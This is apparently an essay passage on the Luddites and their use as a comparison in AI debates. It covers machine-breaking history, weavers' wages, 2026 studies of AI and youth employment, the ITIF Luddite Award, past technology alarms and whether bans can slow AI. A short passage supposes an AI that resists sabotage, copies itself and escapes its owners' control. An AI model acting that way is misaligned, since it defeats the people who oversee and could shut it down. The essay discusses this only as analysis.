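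The authorities were sometimes more lenient. At Lancaster, six men accused of arson at Middleton went free because prosecutors could show only that they had joined the riot. Courts there acquitted dozens of suspected Luddites during 1812. The government also pardoned people who had sworn secret oaths if they swore loyalty to the Crown. Some who came forward may never have been Luddites. Randall mentions 32 colliers who seem to have had no connection with the movement.

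### Why the attacks stopped and what they won

Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to soldiers and spies, the repeal of the Orders in Council, somewhat cheaper food, and some concessions from employers. But large-scale machine-breaking had mostly stopped by the end of April 1812, and the government did not repeal the Orders until June. War with the United States then closed much of the trade that repeal should have reopened. The York hangings came later still. So the attacks on the northern mills probably stopped because the remaining mills were too well defended. Repeal and cheaper food may help explain why the attacks didn't resume.

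General Thomas Maitland, who commanded the troops in the North, also made secret organising much more dangerous. One unit searched the hills at night for gangs to arrest. Magistrates seized suspects in their beds, and Randall thinks they probably tortured some. People who had kept silent for months began to give evidence.

The Midland knitters won the most, at least for a while. In March 1811 hosiers agreed to restore the old prices, and in November they improved their offer. Some makers of black silk stockings added sixpence a pair. In Derby the hosiers gave in just over a week after frame-breaking reached their county. But nobody could force every hosier to keep these agreements, and those who paid less could undersell the rest. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812, and the new Home Secretary, Lord Sidmouth, said he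 hoped nobody would try such a thing again.

In Yorkshire the croppers rid the small workshops of shearing frames but not the large mills, whose cheaper cloth continued to undercut everyone else. Fear of the croppers had gained them more time before 1812. Manufacturers already had shearing frames in 1803, but many held back from using them, partly because they were afraid of what the croppers would do. In Lancashire, Burton announced that he would stop using his steam looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses, but manufacturers made no general agreement to limit the looms.

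The last big attack came at Loughborough on 28 June 1816. John Heathcoat had invented a machine that made lace more cheaply, and his firm had cut wages by a third during the postwar depression. According to Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*, sixteen men led by Towle broke into the factory and destroyed more than fifty of the machines. After the hangings that followed, Luddism in the Midlands died away.

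### Bargaining, revolution or village revolt

Historians agree that Luddism began with poverty and hostility to particular machines, but they disagree about what it became. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson wrote that the working class "was present at its own making", and he gave the Luddites an important part in that process. He saw them as resisting a government that had abandoned its old duty to protect workers and left them to the free market. He also thought the movement "continually trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives". Malcolm Thomis took a much narrower view in 1970. He saw the Luddites as people who broke machines as a deliberate policy and were quite separate from the revolutionaries, food rioters and trade unionists of the time.

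A later study by John Dinwiddy suggests that each was right about different places. It found that industrial protest and radical politics became entangled in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, but only in the later stages, and found no sign of this in the Midlands. Much of the evidence for a planned revolution also came from paid informers, who had a reason to report one. Samuel Whitbread, a member of Parliament, said that ten of the men who turned up in disguise at a meeting near Manchester were spies working for the magistrates. Thompson's case is weaker where it depends on spies' reports, though there were real radicals among the Luddites, and groups did drill at night and steal weapons.

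Hobsbawm's idea of bargaining by riot fits the Midlands best, because the hosiers could meet the knitters' demands by paying more, and attacks decreased when they did. It fits the croppers less well, because the mill owners had bought shearing frames so that they wouldn't need to bargain with them. Hobsbawm also linked such violence to the weakness of early trade unions, but the croppers had one of the strongest unions outside London, and cotton weavers had organised a large strike in 1808.

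Binfield's work on the Luddites' letters supports this regional contrast. The Midland letters often appeal to law and custom, as if the writers still hoped that respectable people would agree with them. The Yorkshire letters are more threatening. Randall's explanation is that the Yorkshire croppers had already lost their fight in Parliament and had nobody left to persuade. But he rejects Binfield's suggestion that Lancashire's cotton workers were too new to have traditions to defend, pointing out that newcomers to the trade picked up its customs very quickly.

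Roberts thinks even the Midland Luddites seem moderate only because historians have focused too much on the town of Nottingham. Of 123 episodes of frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire, only 16 took place in the town. The rest were in villages and small towns, where Luddites also burned haystacks, robbed people at gunpoint and tried to kill witnesses. Many villagers had recently lost the use of common land for grazing and firewood, so falling wages hit them harder. Navickas similarly finds Luddism in the Yorkshire countryside. In April 1812 farmers near Wakefield heard that their threshing machines would be next, and many took them down, so fear of Luddites put many more machines out of use than Luddites ever broke. One farmer, Matthew Tomlinson, thought taking them down was foolish, but he still guarded his haystacks with a gun until nearly one in the morning. Two weeks later, somebody did burn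 a threshing machine a few miles away.

Randall and Roberts draw opposite conclusions from the knitters' 1812 petition to Parliament. Randall takes its more than 10,000 signatures, collected within days, as a sign that most knitters preferred lawful methods, and doubts that frame-breakers and trade unionists were different people. Roberts points out that Nottingham supplied 2,629 signatures and the rest of the county only 2,078, although the rest of the county had about three quarters of the frames. This doesn't prove that villagers preferred frame-breaking, since they may have been harder to reach. But a delegate from one village also complained that the campaign neglected the plain stockings most villagers made, so Roberts is more convincing about the villages.

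### Whether the Luddites opposed technology

Many people now say that the Luddites objected only to how employers used technology, not to technology itself. Griffin makes a version of this claim about machine-breakers in general, and Binfield says that the Luddites were not "universally technophobes". Randall, however, calls resistance to labour-saving technology the "single defining feature" of Luddism, though he also thinks that the modern meaning of the word badly misrepresents the Luddites. Looking at each trade separately makes these statements easier to reconcile.

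The claim is well supported for the Midland knitters. They worked on complicated machines every day, and people had been knitting on frames for about two hundred years. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* explained that Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods they produced. The attack on Hollingworth's house, where the Luddites spared the standard frames, fits this account. They sometimes broke ordinary frames too, but usually those whose operators worked for less than the agreed price.

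The Luddites' objection wasn't always admirable. The cheaper workers they complained about were often women, and the Luddites broke some frames because women operated them. A knitter who defended skill and good quality was also defending a rule that kept the best-paid work for men.

The croppers are much harder to fit into the same story. One Yorkshire owner received a letter from Ned Ludd telling him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" or see his buildings burn. It did not ask for higher wages or better cloth. James Brook, who owned a workshop at Honley, had already taken his new frame apart, fearing an attack. The Luddites came anyway and smashed it, but left all his other shears undamaged. They wanted that machine gone, whoever owned it and however he used it, but they weren't attacking technology in general.

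Many of the Lancashire weavers also opposed steam looms. An informer reported that they were "determined to do away with" them. A letter warned a Stockport manufacturer that the Luddites would destroy his machines whoever owned them, though they had held off burning the factory because other employers rented parts of it. They opposed the technology, though they were careful and selective about it.

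History Today argues that the Luddites' chief motive was to protect their fairly privileged position, not an objection to machinery itself. That is probably true of the croppers, but they still wanted the shearing frames destroyed, because the frames threatened their living.

### How the name became an insult

In 1812 the *Leeds Mercury* explained "Luddites" to its readers as a slang term for the machine-breakers. Many people used the name with approval. Songs praised General Ludd above Robin Hood, and in one Ludd attacks only wide frames and employers who cut the old prices. A few years later even sympathetic writers were telling the Luddites that their economics was mistaken. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who supported many workers' causes, argued in "A Letter to the Luddites" (1816) that there could be no solid objection to machinery, because employers would spend the wages they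 saved on other work. By 1831 he had changed his mind about threshing machines, after farm workers destroyed them across southern England.

Randall blames the modern meaning on the Victorians, who were proud of their industry and remembered the Luddites as people who had blindly opposed it. The historian Jeff Horn describes a similar "heroic story", still common among historians, in which free markets overcome all opposition and the Luddites are a minor obstacle to industrial society. The name could easily become an insult within such a story, because if mechanization was inevitable and would benefit everyone, the croppers must have been stupid or afraid of change to resist it. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", although they had never broken machines or lost work to them.

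Binfield objects to any use of the name "Luddite" outside its historical setting. That seems too strict, since words often drift from their origins, and calling a colleague who avoids email a Luddite makes no claim about 1812. But saying that the original Luddites didn't understand machines is a claim about history, and it is wrong about the framework knitters, who worked machines for a living.

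## The Luddite comparison in arguments about AI

People cite the Luddites on both sides of the argument about AI and jobs. Some think the Luddites' mistake shows that fear of AI is foolish, and others think their complaints show that workers should have a say in how employers use it. Critics have also used the name for people who fear losing control of AI, although the Luddites did not worry that owners would lose control of their machines.

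### The argument that the Luddites were wrong

David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the prospect of AI destroying jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day" on a podcast in 2026. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a longer version of the argument a decade earlier. When it announced the nominees for its annual Luddite Award, ITIF (2015) described "neo-Luddites" who had exchanged their sledgehammers for "bad ideas" and were standing in the way of higher incomes.

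The argument has four steps:

1. The Luddites opposed machines because they expected to be worse off.
2. Machines went on to raise living standards enormously.
3. The Luddites were therefore wrong.
4. People who fear that AI will take their jobs are making the same mistake.

The second step is true over two centuries, but the third doesn't follow from it, because the Luddites were worried about their own wages, not those of their descendants.

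Economists use the term *Luddite fallacy* for the belief, attributed to the Luddites, that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment across the economy. The belief wrongly assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to do. If a machine makes stockings cheaper, customers can spend the money they save on something else, which somebody has to make. The historical record supports the economists, since Britain mechanized for two centuries without running out of jobs. However, a cropper who broke a shearing frame in 1812 didn't have to believe the fallacy, because he could expect to lose his own job even if Britain had plenty of others.

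The economists' reasoning also depends on people having other work they can do at a competitive price. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. One reply is that people could still do whatever work the machines were too scarce to do, much as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But that work might not pay a decent wage. If a machine can do an hour of a typist's work for a dollar, nobody will pay a typist two dollars for it. Past machines never came close to doing everything, so the history of mechanization isn't enough to determine what would happen if AI did.

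### The argument that they were right

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and self-proclaimed Luddite, wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites that has done much to improve their reputation. The book presents their history as a framework for judging new technologies. In the NPR report *Get with the times* (WXPR, 2026), Merchant explains that the Luddites opposed technology "being used to exploit people". In his sense of the word, a Luddite asks how a machine will affect people's lives and work as well as whether it will make somebody rich. In an interview for Current Affairs, *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he described the century of conflict that led up to 1811.

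Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) uses the Luddite comparison to argue that lawmakers should regulate how organisations use AI as well as how companies develop it, with rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. It also recommends that journalists write "error" instead of "hallucination" when a chatbot makes something up, since people can measure and regulate errors.

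This argument works only if the Luddites were right about who would gain and who would lose. The losses must also have been avoidable, because having a say is only useful if it can change the outcome. And today's workers must be in a similar enough position for the same thing to happen to them.

The history behind the argument is sometimes too flattering to the Luddites. Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* points out that the textile industry had used gig mills for more than a century before the Luddites attacked them, and argues that workers acted only when owners used machines to displace people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Luddites feared novelty, but the Yorkshire croppers wanted the shearing frames gone however an owner used them. Merchant's distinction between a machine and its use fits the Midland knitters well but not the croppers, because the purpose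 of a shearing frame was to displace them.

The word "Luddite" was used often in 2026. According to Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?*, the Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", and a group of young New Yorkers call themselves the Luddite Club. Anonymous activists in the city organised a "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. New graduates booed commencement speakers who were optimistic about AI. Some of these people fear for their jobs, but others mainly want to get away from their phones, which has very little to do with the original Luddites' economic complaints. BBC's *Are you a Luddite?* reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's first example of the general anti-technology sense comes from *New Scientist* in 1970, although C. P. Snow had used the word similarly in 1959.

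Binfield's objection to using the name "Luddite" outside its period applies both to people who adopt it and to people who use it as an insult. It is a useful caution about treating the Luddites' experience as evidence about AI, because conditions have changed so much. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. If these conditions helped to cause the Luddites' losses, workers with votes and unions might do better out of AI than the Luddites did out of machinery.

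### What happened to the handloom weavers

Both arguments make claims about wages, and the clearest figures are for cotton weavers, the trade that attacked steam looms in Lancashire. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compile these figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* to examine when workers benefit from machines.

Machines helped the weavers at first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn needed weaving, and spinners who had lost work could learn to use a handloom fairly easily. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many economists of the time concluded from this that displaced workers would always find other work.

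Then weavers' pay collapsed, as the figures below show in old pence (d), of which there were twelve in a shilling:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | 240d | 99d |
| Weekly pay of a cotton factory worker | 121d | 124d |
| Average across both groups | 200d | 108d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

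In 1806 a weaver earned about twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 about a fifth less than one. Prices rose over the same decades, so weavers' real wages fell to about a quarter of their golden-age peak. By 1830 weavers earned 75d a week, and people thought they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's pay would buy. On a crude average of these foods, a week's pay bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

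These figures are imperfect because employers paid weavers by the piece, so earnings varied widely between weavers, and those petitioning Parliament had a reason to exaggerate their poverty. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse "incontrovertible".

It is less certain how much of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay the power loom caused. Much of the early fall probably came from the war's effect on trade and from the number of people who had crowded into a well-paid job that was easy to learn. Piece rates for muslin had been falling since 1800, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, or one for every 88 handloom weavers, and still only one for every 17 in 1820. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a research summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative,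 nevertheless attributes the collapse to the power loom's spread between 1800 and 1820.

The evidence that power looms hurt weavers is stronger for later years. The number of power looms rose almost sixfold between 1813 and 1820, and the earnings of a weaving family in Lancashire halved between 1814 and 1819. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. The historian E. H. Hunt, who was more optimistic about wages in this period, agreed that mechanization after 1820 did the most to lower weavers' pay. The Luddites who attacked steam looms in 1812 were therefore right that the looms would lower weavers' pay, although the looms had probably not lowered it much by then.

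The cotton factories weren't growing fast enough to employ the weavers. Spinning, the obvious alternative, was already done by machines. Some weavers also preferred to stay poor at home, where they chose their own hours, rather than work under a factory's discipline.

### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change" and that he now thought machinery could harm workers.

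Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. In 1817 he had rejected the argument that machines could harm workers, when the economist John Barton put it to him in writing. He then entered Parliament, where he sat on a committee on the poor laws during a period of loud protest by weavers. That makes their explanation plausible, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Other economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, see a smaller change in Ricardo's chapter on machinery, because they think he still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for workers.

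The theory behind his worry depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose a mill replaces 100 weavers with 20 machine minders and makes twice as much cloth. Average output per worker rises tenfold. But if every machine already has its minder, a twenty-first worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one. Wages can still rise if cheaper cloth sells so well that the owner builds more mills, or if other industries expand. They rise more reliably when the technology also creates new kinds of work, as the railways did after 1830.

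### Decades of slow wage growth

The economic historian Robert Allen found that most people, not just weavers, had to wait a long time to gain from machinery. By his estimate, output per worker in Britain rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

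Other economists dispute how slow the growth was. The answer depends on whose wages they use, and on how they measure the prices workers paid:

| Estimate of real wages, 1770 to 1833 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Kelly and colleagues' wages, Allen's prices | 8% | 0.1% |
| Morgan Kelly and colleagues' wages, Gregory Clark's prices | 13% | 0.2% |
| Charles Feinstein's wages | 21% | 0.3% |
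| Gregory Clark's wages | 40% | 0.5% |

Clark, the main optimist, estimates that wages began to rise in the 1810s, whereas Allen and Feinstein estimate that they stayed flat until at least the mid-1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index but say that new data could change the picture. The dispute matters less to the argument about the Luddites than it does to historians, because even Clark estimates wage growth of just half a percent a year, and economists broadly agree that steady growth began only in the mid-to-late 1830s.

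A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been nearly 50 by then, and would have spent most of a working life getting poorer. The average wage eventually rose because other people, many of them not yet born in 1812, got better jobs. The argument that dismisses the comparison is therefore right about the long run, but it doesn't address the losses of people who were alive when the machines arrived. A government that expects AI to make everyone richer in the end would still have to decide what to do for those who lose in the meantime.

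The reclaiming argument is convincing about who lost, but it also needs the losses to have been avoidable. Acemoglu and Johnson think they were, and describe both the machinery and the harsh factory conditions as "choices". Their evidence is that workers did much better after about 1850, when new industries needed new skills and workers were gaining votes and stronger unions. This is suggestive, but these changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from workers' power and how much from technology. An individual mill owner's choices were also limited, because rivals with cheaper cloth could put him out of business.

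Losing out to a technology doesn't by itself entitle workers to a say over it. Customers who could suddenly afford cotton clothes also had an interest in the looms, and so did women whom the old trades kept out of the best-paid work. Workers in a threatened trade can't speak for everyone a technology affects, though there is still a case for consulting them about AI.

### The evidence on AI and jobs in 2026

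Economists can now start to check the comparison against AI's effects on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses, which supports Friedberg. But they also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap had widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

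This doesn't mean that 19% of these young people had lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed occupations had fallen from 100 to 89. Some of the gap could also come from people who switch occupations, since a graduate who gives up on programming and becomes a nurse lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other without being out of work.

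Other countries show parts of the same pattern. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. Canada's figures are less clear. Academica Group's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* summarises an analysis by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, who found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was generally weaker for workers under 30, but also for people without a degree.

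Mehdi and Frenette note that AI's effect is hard to separate from other changes in the labour market. Employers who are nervous about the economy often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, but exposed occupations such as programming could have had other troubles.

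DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies still use AI only modestly. DG Trésor reports an apparent slowdown in young workers' employment and finds the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT, but warns that some firms cite AI to justify redundancies they had other reasons to make. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

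Programming is the closest parallel to the cotton industry. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), notes that employment in programming has fallen over two years in both France and the United States while the value of the industry's output has risen. Cotton weaving's output also grew while many weavers became worse off, though this was because their pay fell, not because they lost their jobs.

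The people affected are different, too. The croppers and knitters were experienced workers defending their trade, and they could organise because they knew one another. In the American data, experienced workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and the losses have fallen on people trying to enter those jobs. A graduate without a job has no employer or workmates to bargain with or alongside. If a company gives its present staff a say over AI, they might reasonably vote to protect their own jobs and let it stop recruiting. The reclaiming argument would then have to include some way to represent people who don't work there yet.

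### The 2015 Luddite Award

ITIF's award was about a different fear, that AI could mean doom for humanity. In December 2015, ITIF invited the public to choose from ten nominees, including campaigners for a ban on killer robots, the paper industry and states that had banned red-light cameras. After a month of voting, ITIF (2016) announced that the winner, with 27% of the vote, was a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned of this danger. Its best-known members were Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

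Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, conceded that neither man was a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. But he complained that talk of a science fiction apocalypse would frighten officials and the public into supporting less AI research, which would deprive everyone of jobs and higher wages. The previous year's award had gone to states that stopped Musk's car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers.

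Gizmodo Australia pointed out that Musk, Hawking and others had signed an open letter calling for responsible oversight of AI so that society would benefit from it. An angrier reply, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, objected that the honest way to answer a mistaken worry is to show why it is mistaken. It also asked whether everyone who supported the nuclear non-proliferation treaty was a Luddite.

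Atkinson's argument works only if the danger is unreal, or at least too small to be worth worrying about. If the danger were real, frightening officials might be a public service. Calling people "Luddites" makes the danger sound unreal without giving a reason to think so. Some critics now use a variant, "Yuddites", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, for people who fear superintelligence.

### Why a stocking frame is a poor precedent

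If the Luddites had been wrong about everything, and every knitter and cropper had been richer by 1815, we would have a reason to worry less about AI and wages. We would still have almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. The Luddites' predictions were about what owners would do with machines that worked properly, whereas people who fear losing control worry about machines that don't do what their owners want.

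A stocking frame had no aims, so it could not act to undo sabotage. When knitters at Arnold removed the jack-wires in February 1811, the frames stopped working. A frame did its harm locally, by lowering the pay of people in the same trade, and it couldn't copy itself or move to another county. An owner who regretted buying one could take it apart, as James Brook did at Honley. An AI could escape only if it differed in these respects, so the Luddite comparison fails on the question of containment.

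A serious reply would be that today's AI is much more like a stocking frame than like Skynet, and that its makers can still switch it off. But that argument relies on evidence about AI and doesn't depend on the history of the Luddites.

The Luddite comparison also fails to support the fear of losing control, even if the Luddites were right about the looms. Brookings assumes that whoever controls a technology decides what it does to society, and argues only about who should be in charge. Yudkowsky and others doubt that anybody would be in charge of a superintelligence. A union with a seat on an AI company's board might win better pay and stronger safety rules, but it would have no more power than the directors over a system that ignored them all.

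### The record of failed alarms

A better reason to cite history is that people have long predicted disaster from new technology and have usually been wrong. After many false alarms, it is sensible to be less alarmed by the next warning. This argument depends on a resemblance between the people who raise alarms, not between a superintelligence and a stocking frame.

The prediction that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment has failed repeatedly. Steven Vallas, a sociologist who studies technology and work, told Northeastern Global News that people were suspicious of microwave ovens, self-checkouts and the early internet until they had used them. ACM Ubiquity adds the supposed dangers of vaccination and genetically modified food, which the evidence contradicts or fails to support. Heeding every such warning would have meant rejecting many useful technologies.

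But the size of the record depends on who is counted, and a fair count would include only people who predicted serious harm and explained how it would happen. Most of the other nominees for ITIF's award weren't predicting a catastrophe. States that limited licence plate readers were restricting surveillance, the paper industry was protecting its sales, and someone who dislikes self-checkouts hasn't made a forecast that could turn out wrong.

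A record of past alarms would also have to include the ones that were right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. He was right, but the industry kept selling leaded petrol for half a century. Doctors who warned about asbestos were also right. People remember these cases as scandals or public health stories, and seldom think of them when they list the warnings that proved wrong.

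Some alarms are hard to classify because people acted on them. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the worst never happened. Someone who only checks whether the predicted disaster arrived would count this as a failed alarm, even though it succeeded by prompting governments to act. If AI developers heed a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning will look foolish in the same way.

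Even a long run of false alarms doesn't reduce the chance that the next one is true to zero. By a standard rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n false alarms in a row. After 50, it is 1 in 52, or about 2%. The rule treats all alarms as equally believable, which is the point in dispute, but it shows how much a record of nothing but false alarms could establish. Such a record is a good reason to stay calm, but the next alarm should still be checked, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing.

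If an earlier warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Any list of such warnings that people can read will therefore contain only false alarms, whether the true risk was one in a million or one in two. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called a related effect the "anthropic shadow", because the need for surviving observers hides part of the record of past catastrophes.

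The record is still useful as evidence, because the effect is weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If new technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have noticed, so the lack of such disasters is some evidence that technologies rarely come close to killing everyone. Philosophers also disagree about how far the effect goes. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but his survival still seems to need explaining, and the obvious explanation is that the marksmen weren't trying to hit him. Similarly, someone who was sure that a technology would kill everyone and then lived through its arrival should become less sure of the theory behind the prediction.

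Very few past alarms were about extinction, and scientists dealt with the best-known ones by checking whether the feared mechanism could work. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it couldn't. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The Earth's survival was weak evidence, since nobody could have observed anything else, so they also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that they would have trapped any such black holes and been destroyed, but astronomers can still see them.

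Neither group of physicists needed to know how many earlier alarms had been false. Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one that reassured Teller's colleagues, or knows of distant planets whose inhabitants built a superintelligence and survived.

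## Whether opposition can stop or slow a technology

Vinge thought warnings could not stop the development of superhuman AI. He wrote in his 1993 paper that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

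### The ban on thinking machines in *Dune*

Vinge's example of such a law was a ban on "a machine in the form of the mind of man", a slightly altered line from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). About ten thousand years before the story begins, people across the galaxy destroyed their computers and robots in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad, then made the ban a religious commandment. It still holds in the novel, so trained people called Mentats do the calculations, and starship pilots take a drug that helps them see a safe course. The crusade's name probably refers to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its newer machines in case they came to dominate people.

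In arguments about AI, "Butlerian Jihad" now means a total ban, or a popular movement to bring one about. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, called for a Butlerian Jihad in a 2021 essay, while opponents of a ban use the phrase to make its supporters sound like fanatics. A character in *Dune* says that people had handed their thinking over to machines, and that this only let other people with machines enslave them. Like the Luddites' complaint, this one is about the machines' owners. The phrase suggests a war against machines that rebelled, and machines do become the tyrants in prequels that Frank Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson decades later.

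A ban's success in a novel isn't evidence that a real one would last. Vinge's claim that a ban must fail also needs checking against real bans.

### What Vinge's claim requires

The claim seems to need three premises:

1. The advantage is so large that somebody will always want it.
2. Rivals can't watch one another well enough to be sure that nobody is building the machine.
3. No ban can hold everywhere, so the work will continue somewhere.

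If all of this is true, a country that bans the machines gives up the advantage and gets no lasting safety in return. But "merely" also implies that a delay is worth nothing. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to this habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. If people need ten more years to learn how to control a superintelligence, a ban that fails after ten years will have given them enough time.

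Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, also doubts that economic forces are as strong as Vinge supposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Penicillin was delayed because nobody with enough money and determination took it up, not because anyone opposed it.

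The advantage also depends on surviving the technology. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and in an ordinary arms race a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In the other versions, building might destroy everything both players have:

| Your result if... | Both build | Only you build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
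|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building is safe | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Building always destroys everything | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Building has a 50% chance of destroying everything | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, no matter what the other player does, you should build if the chance that building destroys everything is below 45%, and hold back if it is above 90%. At 50%, you should copy the other player.

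Grace made the numbers up, and points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss were 1,000 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 1%, while the upper one would stay at 90%. Across nearly the whole range, then, each player should build only if they expect the other to. That makes the second premise, about watching rivals, much more important than the size of the prize.

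The game also makes Vinge's remark about "deadly fear" look odd, since a government that was sure the machine would kill everyone would have no reason to build it. But Vinge could reply that the players may disagree about the odds. A player who thinks the danger is negligible will build it, and the others may then decide they must build it too.

### Threshing machines after 1830

The poorest opponents of a machine may have been among the most successful. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income. Then horse-powered machines let one worker do the work of five. Griffin describes how a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers in Kent warned local farmers to stop using the machines, and some did. On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men broke a threshing machine in the Kent hamlet of Wingmore. A court gave the first offenders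 only four days in jail, which workers elsewhere took as approval. The riots became known as the Swing Riots, after threatening letters signed "Swing".

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 riots across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with the machines and 13.6% in parishes without them. To test whether the machines caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew mostly on lighter soils, and soil type had no connection with unrest before 1830. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, so the machines were probably a cause.

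The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities hanged only 19 people. The effect on the machines is less certain. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The 2020 version doesn't include that result, so the result deserves less weight than the rest. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the rioters the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Steam threshing eventually replaced hand threshing, but a labourer who got ten or twenty more winters of work had gained a great deal.

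The labourers had advantages that the croppers in Yorkshire lacked. Soldiers could guard a mill from behind its stone walls, but they couldn't guard every barn in southern England. The machines also saved farmers little, because farmers paid a local tax to support the unemployed, so a man who lost his winter's threshing still cost them money. Cobbett called the threshing machine "by no means a profitable concern", and some small farmers who couldn't afford one were glad to see their richer neighbours' machines broken.

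### The biologists' pause

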